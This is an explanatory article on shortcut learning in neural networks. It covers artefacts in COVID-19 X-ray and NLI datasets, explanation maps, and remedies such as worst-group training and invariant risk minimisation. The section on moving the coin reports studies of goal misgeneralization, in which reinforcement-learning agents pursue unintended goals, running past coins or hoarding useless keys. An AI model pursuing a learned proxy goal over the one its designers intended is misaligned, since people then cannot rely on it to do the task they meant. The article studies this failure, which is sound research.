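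Many COVID-19 detectors had an even easier shortcut. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks as several recent publications had. Their 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific papers and from web pages, while all the X-rays of other people came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had expected fewer artefacts in X-rays from a single region, but networks trained on the Valencia images also did much worse on the first collection. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts were a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic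 found a lack of clinically viable models.

A lower score elsewhere does not prove that a network uses a shortcut, because other things differ between hospitals too. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, so the same X-ray could have had a different label in Indiana. Scores can also fall within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report a COVID-19 classifier that scored 0.76 on its first collection of patients and 0.67 on patients from eleven further months at the same institution. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop they had found. It remained when they used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

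A good score on data from another source can also be misleading, because some shortcuts work in both places. In the COVID-19 collections, sick and healthy patients were positioned differently in front of the machine, and part of this difference was the same in both collections. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may do well at every hospital, but it will miss patients who have not been treated yet.

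### Hiding what the task requires

Another kind of test removes the information that the task should depend on. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the second sentence is "The man is asleep", nobody can tell which answer is right without reading the first.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that was given only the second sentence of each pair. On SNLI, the best-known collection of such pairs, it chose the correct label about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for always choosing the most common of the three labels. On a newer and more varied collection, it was correct 53 per cent of the time.

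The artefacts came from the people who had written the second sentences. Each was given a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They often used words such as "nobody" or "no" in the false sentences. They tended to make the true ones by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", and they often added details to the uncertain ones, such as a reason for what someone was doing.

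A classifier that never sees the first sentence can't compare the two, so any accuracy above 34 per cent must come from regularities in the second sentences. This reveals a flaw in the dataset but doesn't show what any particular network has learned. A network that reads both sentences may ignore "nobody" and compare their meanings, but a score of 67 per cent is no longer evidence that it does. Gururangan and colleagues also found that existing programs did much worse on the pairs that the one-sentence classifier got wrong. This suggests that the programs had learned similar cues, though those pairs may be harder for other reasons too.

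Ranking X-rays by hospital alone is a test of the same kind, and so is Verma's classifier that sorted news articles by their subject field. Such tests take little effort and need no new data, but the designers have to name a part of the input that is essential to the task. If a model succeeds without that part, the data contain an artefact, though there may still be one if it fails. For example, if true sentences share more words with the caption than false ones do, a network can count shared words, and no test on the second sentence alone will reveal that it does so.

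### Changing one thing at a time

One can find out what a particular network uses by changing a single feature of the input and seeing whether the answer changes. If a shop's program labels a mug a bowl when somebody moves it to the white table, the program depends on the table. This test is more direct than trying a network in another hospital, where hundreds of things change at once.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a network that detects COVID-19 in X-rays relied on the small markers radiographers use to label the left and right sides of the body. The markers looked different in the images of COVID-19 patients because those images came from other hospitals. The researchers swapped the markers between an image of a patient with the disease and one of a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell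 by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it.

Any edit to an image could change a network's output simply because the result looks odd. A control experiment therefore swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size as the marker between the two images. None of these swaps lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the sick patient as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised them more for the healthy patient. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where those of COVID-19 patients tended to be, raised the odds about 700-fold. These effects are extreme, but each figure comes from only one or two images, so they show that the network could use the markers and the shoulders, but not how often it did.

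The weakness of this method is that somebody must suspect the marker before swapping it, and an X-ray has too many features to try them all. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more systematic version for datasets, in which the researchers trained a separate network to detect each suspected cue, such as the sharpness of the image. If that network could tell the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, a model trained on the collection could exploit the cue. They found both sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a widely used public collection. They found neither in three collections put together by medical professionals, but those collections could still contain cues for which they had not built a detector.

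### Maps of what mattered

Explanation maps, such as the saliency map that showed Dietterich that his classifier was ignoring the insects, seem to solve this problem, because nobody needs to have a suspicion beforehand. One way to produce a map is to start from the network's output and divide it among the units that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed:

share of unit j = (contribution of j ÷ sum of all contributions) × output

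One method divides the network's whole output among the pixels of the image by working back through all the layers. If the output is 8 and two units contributed 6 and 2, those are their shares. If the first unit got two thirds of its input from one pixel and one third from another, those pixels receive 4 and 2. Other methods hide parts of the image at random and measure how the output changes.

The best-known demonstration used a deliberately bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained it on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and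 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw maps marking the snow as what the classifier had used, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment studied the students, and it is fairly good evidence that the maps are useful. But it had no comparison group, and being asked the same question twice may have made some students more suspicious. People still misreport the experiment. Delzer and Bender cite it to show how common such correlations are in popular datasets, without mentioning that Ribeiro and colleagues chose the photos to create the correlation.

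A similar case happened by accident. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, made maps for a classifier that recognised horses in a standard photo collection. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it.) For some photos, the map marked a copyright notice at the edge of the picture instead of the horse. About a fifth of the horse photos carried this notice. When the researchers pasted it onto a photo of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The classifier used an older statistical technique, although people usually tell this as a story about neural networks. The map suggested what to paste, but the pasting test is better evidence because it shows that the notice was enough to change the answer.

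### What the maps miss

A map can easily reveal that a network relies on snow or a copyright notice, because each occupies its own part of the picture. But a map shows only location, and several features can share one location. An elephant's outline and its skin are in nearly the same pixels, so a map that marks the elephant does not reveal whether the network used shape or texture. Other cues, such as sharpness, are spread across the whole image. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for their network to identify the source with at least 95 per cent confidence. A pneumonia detector that relied on the source could therefore produce a map that highlights the lungs, which would wrongly reassure a doctor.

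DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but in others they highlighted the side markers, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm, which radiologists don't normally examine for signs of COVID-19. Someone who saw only a few of the maps that highlighted the lungs could have approved the network.

The number of maps matters because an artefact may be absent from most images. If one horse photo in five has a copyright notice, a person who looks at ten maps has an 11 per cent chance of missing it. If only one photo in a hundred has the mark, they would need to look at about 300 maps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

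Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the person doesn't know what to look for, which is the case that matters most in practice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they trained networks to rely on artefacts that the researchers had introduced, then checked whether several kinds of explanation would reveal them. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanation maps also pointed to an artefact that the network was not using.

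A newer kind of explanation shows which feature affects the classifier's answer, as well as where it is in the image. Software alters an image just enough to change the answer, and a person then compares the two versions. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, a classifier was meant to recognise smiles, and the training photos had a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the software made the watermark bolder and left the mouth unchanged. But producing such images is slow, and the software can add faint noise that changes the classifier's answer but means nothing to a person.

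### Looking for patterns across many explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method called SpRAy, which makes a map for every image and sorts similar maps into groups, so that a person only has to inspect a few groups rather than thousands of individual maps. One group of horse maps might mark the animal and another the copyright notice.

Delzer and Bender gave this method a hard test. They used five kinds of images, mostly in collections of 1,000, in which an unintended feature almost always agreed with the label. In four of the five, each combination that broke the pattern had only ten images. They made two versions of most collections, with different proportions of the unintended feature, and checked how often SpRAy's groups correctly identified that feature.

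| Images | Intended feature | Unintended feature | Labels that were right, by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82–100% |
| Faces, smiling or not | Mouth | Boldness of a watermark | 20–99% in one version, unusable in the other |
| Faces, blond or not | Hair colour | Gender | Unusable in both versions |
| Tissue, cancerous or not | Signs of cancer | Colour typical of the hospital | 65–100% in one version, unusable in the other |
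| Ovarian follicles, by stage | Layers of cells | Size | 63–97% |

The method worked reliably only on the artificial squares. In the test with smiling faces, it marked 30 unsmiling people as having a bold watermark, but only six did. This is surprising because a copyright notice had been the main example of what the method could find. But Delzer and Bender's watermark appeared on every photo and varied only in boldness, and with ten exceptions in 1,000 images, the method had very little to find. It would probably do better with more exceptions.

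Even these results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers already knew which unintended feature to look for. Automatic sorting almost never produced usable groups, so they plotted the maps as points on a screen, tried many settings and drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't know the feature beforehand could have done the same. Clearer maps did not reliably lead to better groups.

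Some of SpRAy's failures were informative. Among the tissue images, it picked out a few with a black bar across them but missed the difference in colour. All the images with a bar showed healthy tissue, so the bar predicted the label. It sorted the photos of blond and dark-haired people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they were looking for something else, but someone with no expectations might have been glad to learn of them.

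Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe the patterns in words instead. They trained classifiers to recognise five target sounds, and for each one chose clips that also contained another sound, such as applause with laughter. To explain a classifier's answer, they silenced short stretches of a clip, measured the effect, and kept only the most influential tenth. Six AI models wrote captions for the remaining audio. A language model condensed the captions for 30 clips into five concepts per target sound, and the researchers kept a concept if it came from the captions of at least three of the six models.

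They first tested each classifier on clips with and without the extra sound to establish which ones had learned a shortcut. Each score is the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier got right.

| Target and extra sound | Score with extra sound | Score without it | Extra sound among the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes, "laughter" |
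| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Only as "continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes, "male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes, "speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | No, and no sign of a shortcut |

This result is better than SpRAy's, but the problem was easier because every training clip of the target contained the extra sound. From "continuous sound", a careful listener would at least have known which clips to play again. One of the six audio models had identified the wind, but the rule that three must agree removed its answer.

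Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, which is true of the extra sounds they planted. But the concepts for ordinary applause, without laughter, included "explosion" and "beep". "Explosion" was a mistake by the audio models, and "beep" was probably music that the editing had cut short. More of the models agreed on "beep" than on "applause". Someone who didn't know how the researchers had built the data would have had to investigate both "explosion" and "beep".

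### Recognising an artefact

All these methods end with a person looking at a marker, a group of images or a word and having to recognise it as an artefact. This can be hard even when the artefact is conspicuous. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. Zech and colleagues found the reason only by going through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a pneumonia detector could have gained from the difference between the two sets of images.

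Other cases need expert knowledge. Growing follicles are usually larger than those at the earliest stage, so a layperson who learned that a network classified them by size would probably find this sensible. A biologist would know that the stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, and that size is only correlated with it.

"Crowd noise" was another of the concepts for ordinary applause, and the labels of 21 of the 30 clips did mention a crowd. Most applause comes from crowds, so a classifier that relies on crowd noise will usually be right. Whether crowd noise is an artefact depends on whether the designers also want the classifier to recognise one person clapping in an empty room.

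## Why is it hard to make a network attend to the intended features?

A network still relies on an artefact after somebody has recognised it, and nobody can simply tell an image classifier to ignore the table. The designers can change the examples, the quantity that training minimises, or some of the weights. Each remedy needs information that the original examples and labels don't contain, and getting it is usually the hard part. Researchers devised most of the methods between 2017 and 2024, and Delzer and Bender compared five of them in 2026.

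### Moving the coin

The agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin was playing CoinRun, a video game that researchers designed to test how well agents cope with new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original version, in which the character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

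An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score means little without a comparison. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that the examples don't have to cover every position. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

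This result is encouraging, but the circumstances were favourable. Two per cent of 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels, which software can generate for almost nothing, whereas a hospital would have to find 2,000 patients. The share needed also varies between tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and then let its position vary within a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

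The share of counterexamples needed also depends on the shortcut. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) studied programs that answer questions about a passage of text. The easiest shortcuts to learn, such as relying on the answer's position in the passage, needed the smallest share of counterexamples. For harder ones, such as matching words between the question and the passage, adjusting the share wasn't enough.

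To make counterexamples, designers also have to know which unintended rule the network may have learned. Langosco and colleagues' agent consisted of an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Moving the coin provides counterexamples to both rules. If a designer had suspected only the wall and added extra walls throughout the levels, the actor's rule would not have changed.

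Some shortcuts are much less obvious than the position of a coin. In another game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. To prevent this, someone would have had to think, before training, of varying the ratio of keys to chests.

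### Training for the worst group

If the data already contain a few exceptions, the designers can give them more weight. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with a dataset they called Waterbirds. They placed photos of birds on backgrounds of land or water, usually matching the bird's habitat, and trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

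The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

R(w) = max over groups g of (average loss on the examples in g)

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 photos of mugs and bowls follow the table-colour pattern and 50 break it. The table-colour rule makes 50 errors, while a shape rule that gets 8 per cent of photos wrong in every group makes 80, so the table-colour rule has the lower average error. But the table-colour rule gets all of the exceptions wrong, while the shape rule gets only 8 per cent of them wrong, so the shape rule has the lower worst-group error.

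In practice, the software gives each group a weight q and updates it as training goes on:

q_g ← q_g · e^(η · loss on g), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1

A group with a high loss gains weight, and its examples then have more influence on the network. The change in the objective was not enough by itself, as the Waterbirds results show:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
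|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group, standard settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty on weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty on weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty, allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Under standard settings, worst-group training helped somewhat on Waterbirds but not at all on a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise hair colour and gender was the misleading cue. On the faces, ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group. The networks were large enough to memorise the exceptions, and when the loss is close to zero on every training image, worst-group training has almost nothing left to improve.

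Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder by strengthening a standard penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which they set to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds. A network under such a penalty can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. The network mostly got the exceptions wrong under ordinary training. With worst-group training, it got at least 97.5 per cent of every group right in training, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images.

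The network still generalized less well on small groups than on large ones. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. The amount added for a group of 56 examples is ten times the amount for a group of 5,600.

A simpler approach is to show the network every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0 per cent, compared with 91.4 for worst-group training and 63.7 for ordinary training. On pairs of sentences in which words such as "never" suggest a contradiction, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, scoring 64.8 per cent against 66.4, while worst-group training reached 77.7. The network had learned the few rare examples almost perfectly at the expense of the other groups.

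To get these gains, someone has to label the background of every training image, which means identifying the artefact before training starts. Every group also needs some examples. If the shop has no photos of mugs on the white table, that group has no loss to minimise, and the method can't help with it.

### Features that hold in every environment

In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features that have the same relationship to the label in every "environment", such as a hospital or a photo session. The designers have to record which environment each example comes from, but nobody has to name the artefact.

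Suppose the shop holds two photo sessions with equal numbers of mugs and bowls. In one session, 90 per cent of the mugs are on wood and 90 per cent of the bowls on white, and in the other session both figures are 70 per cent. A classifier that uses only the table should be much more confident in the first session. The ideal score for a wooden table, measured as the logarithm of the odds of a mug, is ln(90/10), or about 2.2, in the first session and ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in the second. No single score is right for both. If shape is equally reliable in the two sessions, one score for shape suits both. The usual form of the method adds a penalty to the loss L of each environment e:

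minimise the sum over e of L_e + λ · (∂L_e/∂s)²

Here s is a factor that multiplies the network's output, and training keeps it at 1. The derivative is zero if slightly changing the network's confidence would not reduce the loss in that environment. A network that relies on the table can't make the derivative zero in both sessions at once.

The method depends on the artefact varying between environments. If all the mugs are on a wooden table in every session, the table is as stable as the mugs' shape and also passes the test. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a more general result, which is another form of the underdetermination argument. Two different causal accounts can produce exactly the same training data but differ in which feature is stable, so even a cleverer objective can't, in general, identify the shortcut without extra information.

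The specialised methods were also disappointing in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a shared set of tests called DomainBed and found that ordinary training often did just as well when it was tuned as carefully. Delzer and Bender count this among several independent comparisons with mixed results, and point out that the gains in the original papers often depended on the particular data and training set-up. Some of the improvement researchers had credited to new objectives probably came from the way they ran their experiments, though these results don't mean that ordinary training avoids shortcuts.

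### Penalising the wrong explanation

Another idea is to use explanation maps during training instead of only afterwards. In 2017 Ross and colleagues proposed a method called Right for the Right Reasons, in which a person marks the parts of each input that shouldn't matter. In simplified form, training then minimises

usual loss + λ · sum over marked pixels of (∂output/∂pixel)²

The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel measures how much a small change in that pixel changes the output. If a copyright notice is always in the corner of the horse photos, the designers can mark the corner and penalize the network during training for responding to it. They don't need any horse photos without the notice, which is an advantage over worst-group training, which does need them.

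However, marking pixels has the same weakness as the maps themselves, because it works only if the artefact has its own place in the picture. Later methods therefore work on a hidden layer. One way is to take images of the same class, average the layer's output for those with the artefact, and subtract the average for those without it. The result is a direction, v, that roughly represents the artefact. The designers can then penalise the network for responding to changes along v, or remove the differences between images along it:

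a ← a − (a · v)v + (z · v)v

Here a is the hidden layer's output for an image, v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the average output for images without the artefact. After this step every image's output has the same component along v, so the later layers can't use that component to distinguish classes. But if v overlaps with the direction for the intended feature, the step also removes part of that feature. The estimate of v may be poor when there are few examples, and someone still has to label which images contain the artefact.

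More recent work tries to do without these labels. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) search each training image for the regions whose removal pushes the network towards a wrong answer. They fill those regions with blurred or averaged colours and train on the altered image with its original label. A network that recognises swans only by their heads then has to learn the neck and wings as well. They report gains of 5.7 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photos and 18.0 per cent on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

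These are the developers' own figures, and they measure accuracy rather than reliance on a known artefact. The method makes the network use more cues, which should help when one of them is missing. But the search finds whatever the network relies on, whether or not it is part of the swan, so blurring the head could also teach the network to rely more on the water.

### Retraining only the last layer

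Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a method that needs much less computation. They trained a network normally, then retrained only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. According to Delzer and Bender, a set a quarter the size of the original training data was enough to match worst-group training. The retraining works best with images the network hasn't seen before.

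The last layer only combines features that the earlier layers have already computed. If retraining it makes a network classify waterbirds on land correctly, the network must already have been computing something useful about the birds but giving too much weight to the background. This agrees with the experiments in which a simple classifier could identify an object's shape from the hidden layers of a network that classified images by texture. In such cases, designers have to correct how the network uses its features, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it new ones.

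A network can't attend to the intended feature if its earlier layers never learned it, and they may not have learned it if a shortcut was much easier to compute. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, according to which speakers shorten words to save effort, as when "airplane" becomes "plane". What is easy for a speaker depends on the anatomy of speech and the language they already know, while what is easy for a network depends on its architecture and training data. Designers can therefore make the intended feature easier to learn, for instance by starting from a network already trained on many other photos.

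### How the methods compare now

Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under deliberately difficult conditions, applying each to the same flawed networks. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight of each combination that broke the pattern.

One of these, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates the missing counterexamples. Software alters each image until the network changes its answer, for example by making the watermark bolder, and a teacher then judges whether the class has changed too. If the person in the image still isn't smiling, the altered image goes into the training set with the label "not smiling". Retraining on many such images weakens the link between the watermark and the label.

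The table gives worst-group accuracy when the other four methods had correct labels for the artefact. In most collections, two of the four combinations were rare.

| Images | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Worst-group training | Direction removed | Direction penalised | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
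| Smiling or not | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond or not | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancerous or not | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancerous or not, one rare combination | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Ovarian follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Nearly every method helped in most cases, but none made the networks reliable. In the collection of smiling and unsmiling faces, even the best method classified only half of the worst group correctly. Generating counterexamples gave the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine collections. However, it lowered accuracy on the worst group in one of the two cancer collections, and Delzer and Bender couldn't determine why, because judging the altered tissue images takes a specialist.

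The comparison also favours that method. The teacher was another network, trained on data without the artefact. In practice, a person would have to do the teaching, judging four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. A teacher who can correctly label any image also supplies much more information than a list of which images contain the artefact.

The two methods that did worst on average were both tested at a disadvantage. Worst-group training normally starts from scratch, but here it started from networks that had already memorised the exceptions. There were no unseen images to spare for retraining the last layer, so that method used 32 images from the training set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, which left almost no error to learn from. The follicle set, however, had 372 images for retraining, of which the network classified only 81.6 per cent correctly,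 and last-layer retraining achieved its best result in the table there.

Retraining the last layer failed on the squares, and a shortage of useful examples explains this better than Delzer and Bender's suggestion that it failed partly because simple features are easier to separate in earlier layers. When they generated counterexamples and again retrained only the last layer, worst-group accuracy on the squares rose from 1.8 to 88.3 per cent. The earlier layers must therefore have contained enough information about the intended feature.

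These results depend on correct labels for the artefact. When the researchers used labels from SpRAy, the method that groups explanation maps, they could test only five of the nine collections, because the labels for the others were too poor. The results were usually worse than with correct labels. On the follicles, penalising the direction raised average accuracy over the groups from 72.5 to 79.8 per cent with correct labels, but lowered it to 68.8 per cent with SpRAy's labels.

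### When the validation set has the same flaw

Most of these methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer to correct. Designers normally try many settings and keep the ones that do best on a validation set, which consists of examples they hold back from training. If the validation set contains the same artefact as the training data, the network that exploits the artefact most can score highest. Delzer and Bender's flawed networks, including their cancer detector, came from this procedure.

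Measuring each group separately avoids this if each group has enough images. In most of Delzer and Bender's validation sets, the rare combinations had two images each, so a network's accuracy on such a group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A network that classifies 40 per cent of a group correctly has a 16 per cent chance of getting both images right. If the designers try twenty settings that each produce a network this inaccurate, and the networks' errors are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one network gets a perfect score.

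This happened in a milder form when the researchers removed the artefact's direction from networks that recognised blond hair. In one version of the collection, correcting the network near its start worked best on the validation images, but correcting a middle layer would have been better on the test images. Methods with more settings were affected more, because a long search is more likely to find a network that happens to do well on two particular images. Worst-group training improved the networks by less but was more consistent, probably because it had only one important setting.

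The problem is hard to get around because designers need exceptions to correct the network, choose the settings and check the result, and the stronger the artefact is, the fewer exceptions there are. Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks with 56 exceptions in the smallest Waterbirds group and well over a thousand in the other two collections. They got much better results, but someone had already solved part of the problem by collecting and labelling the right examples.

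### One shortcut in place of another

Delzer and Bender tested one artefact at a time, but real data usually have several. In 2023 Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on others. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) also highlights the result.

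A small extension of the two-input classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose the shop's photos differ in lighting as well as in the colour of the table. The table has size 2, the lighting 1.5 and the object's shape 1, and all three always agree with the label. Each supplies a share of the margin in proportion to the square of its size:

| Feature | Share of the margin at first | Share after the table is randomised |
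|---|---|---|
| Table | 55% | 0% |
| Lighting | 31% | 69% |
| Shape | 14% | 31% |

If a customer's lighting is the reverse of the shop's but the tables still match, the original classifier gets every photo right, because the table and the shape together outweigh the lighting (55 + 14 against 31). The corrected classifier gets every photo wrong, because the lighting now outweighs the shape. The correction did what the designers wanted and even doubled the influence of the shape, but it also removed the cue that had been compensating for the lighting, which nobody had noticed. A test that varied only the table would have shown a clear improvement.

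The remedy would be to vary the lighting too, along with every other accidental feature. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes doing this with edits that leave the label unchanged, such as replacing a background, removing a watermark or rewriting an irrelevant phrase. If the edits cover every shortcut and the network's answers don't change under any of them, its answers depend only on the intended features. But any set of edits people can draw up for real data covers only some of the shortcuts, just as Pomerleau's structured noise covered guardrails and passing cars but not a change in the road's width.

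## Do larger models and datasets remove the problem?

Many of the networks described so far learned from a single source, such as one photo session or one stretch of road. Current models learn from millions or billions of images and much of the public web, so they may have outgrown the problem. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that the tank story exaggerates the danger for modern image networks, for several reasons:

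- Photos in a large collection come from many people, places and cameras, which dilutes the accidents of any one source. A cheap trick that works for one of ImageNet's many categories also rarely works for the rest.
- Designers usually start from a network already trained on such a collection and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specific set of examples. The network already detects edges and shapes, so it is unlikely to fall back on something as crude as brightness.
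- Augmentation randomly shifts, crops, flips, brightens or darkens the training photos, so brightness and position no longer reliably indicate the label.
- Errors in use supply counterexamples for further training.

Gwern adds that people routinely apply image networks to new kinds of pictures with considerable success. He argues that if shortcuts often made real systems useless, critics should be able to name many such systems instead of repeating a legend. He also considers wrong objectives a greater danger than biased data.

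However, higher scores on held-out tests could have several explanations. Larger models may use fewer shortcuts. They may have lost the crude ones but kept others that are too subtle for people to notice. Or they may use much the same shortcuts as smaller models, while researchers seldom run the tests that would reveal them.

### Can many sources dilute an artefact?

Suppose 100 shops contribute photos of mugs and bowls. Each shop puts its mugs on one colour of table and its bowls on the other, and chooses at random which goes where. Within one shop, the table predicts the label perfectly. Across all the shops, the choices mostly cancel out. With k shops, the remaining correlation between table and label is typically about

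1/√k

or 0.1 for 100 shops, compared with 1 for a single shop.

This doesn't help if all the shops make the same choice, as dermatologists do with their rulers. It may also fail if the network can recognise which shop a photo came from, because it could then learn that a wooden table means "mug" in one shop and "bowl" in another. That rule is more complicated than one about tables alone, so the network may not learn it, but it would fit every photo.

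In 2011, Torralba and Efros trained an older type of classifier to identify which of 12 well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger and more varied collections: YFCC, with 100 million images from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the internet; and DataComp, with a billion images from a web crawl. They trained a network on a million images from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It classified 84.7 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80 per cent in 16 of them. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for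 as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent.

The newer collections clearly still differ in ways that a network can detect, and even a network with 7,000 weights scored 72.4 per cent. But the two studies don't show that collections have become easier to tell apart, because the classifiers had improved and choosing between three collections is easier than choosing between twelve.

With 10,000 training images per collection, augmentation raised the accuracy of recognising the sources from 43.2 per cent to 72.4 per cent. Altering the images makes them harder to memorise, so the network has to find regularities that survive the alterations. Augmentation therefore protects against the cues it varies but can make a network better at using others.

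### What gives a collection away?

Liu and He thought the network was using more than faint technical traces, because it still did well after they blurred the images, added noise or changed the colours. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a technical trace that can survive such changes. Original image sizes tend to differ between collections, and resizing the images to the network's standard size leaves faint marks that depend on the original size.

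They showed this by giving trained networks meaningless computer-generated textures. Three networks each assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures to DataComp when the textures were made at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in that dataset. They also weakened the marks by shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the standard size. The networks' accuracy fell from 84–87 per cent to 68–72 per cent.

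Saleknia and Sabokrou also had software sort the images into three groups by content, without any information about the collections. The groups matched the collections for only 47 per cent of the images, so the researchers concluded that the real differences in content between the collections are much smaller than earlier work suggested.

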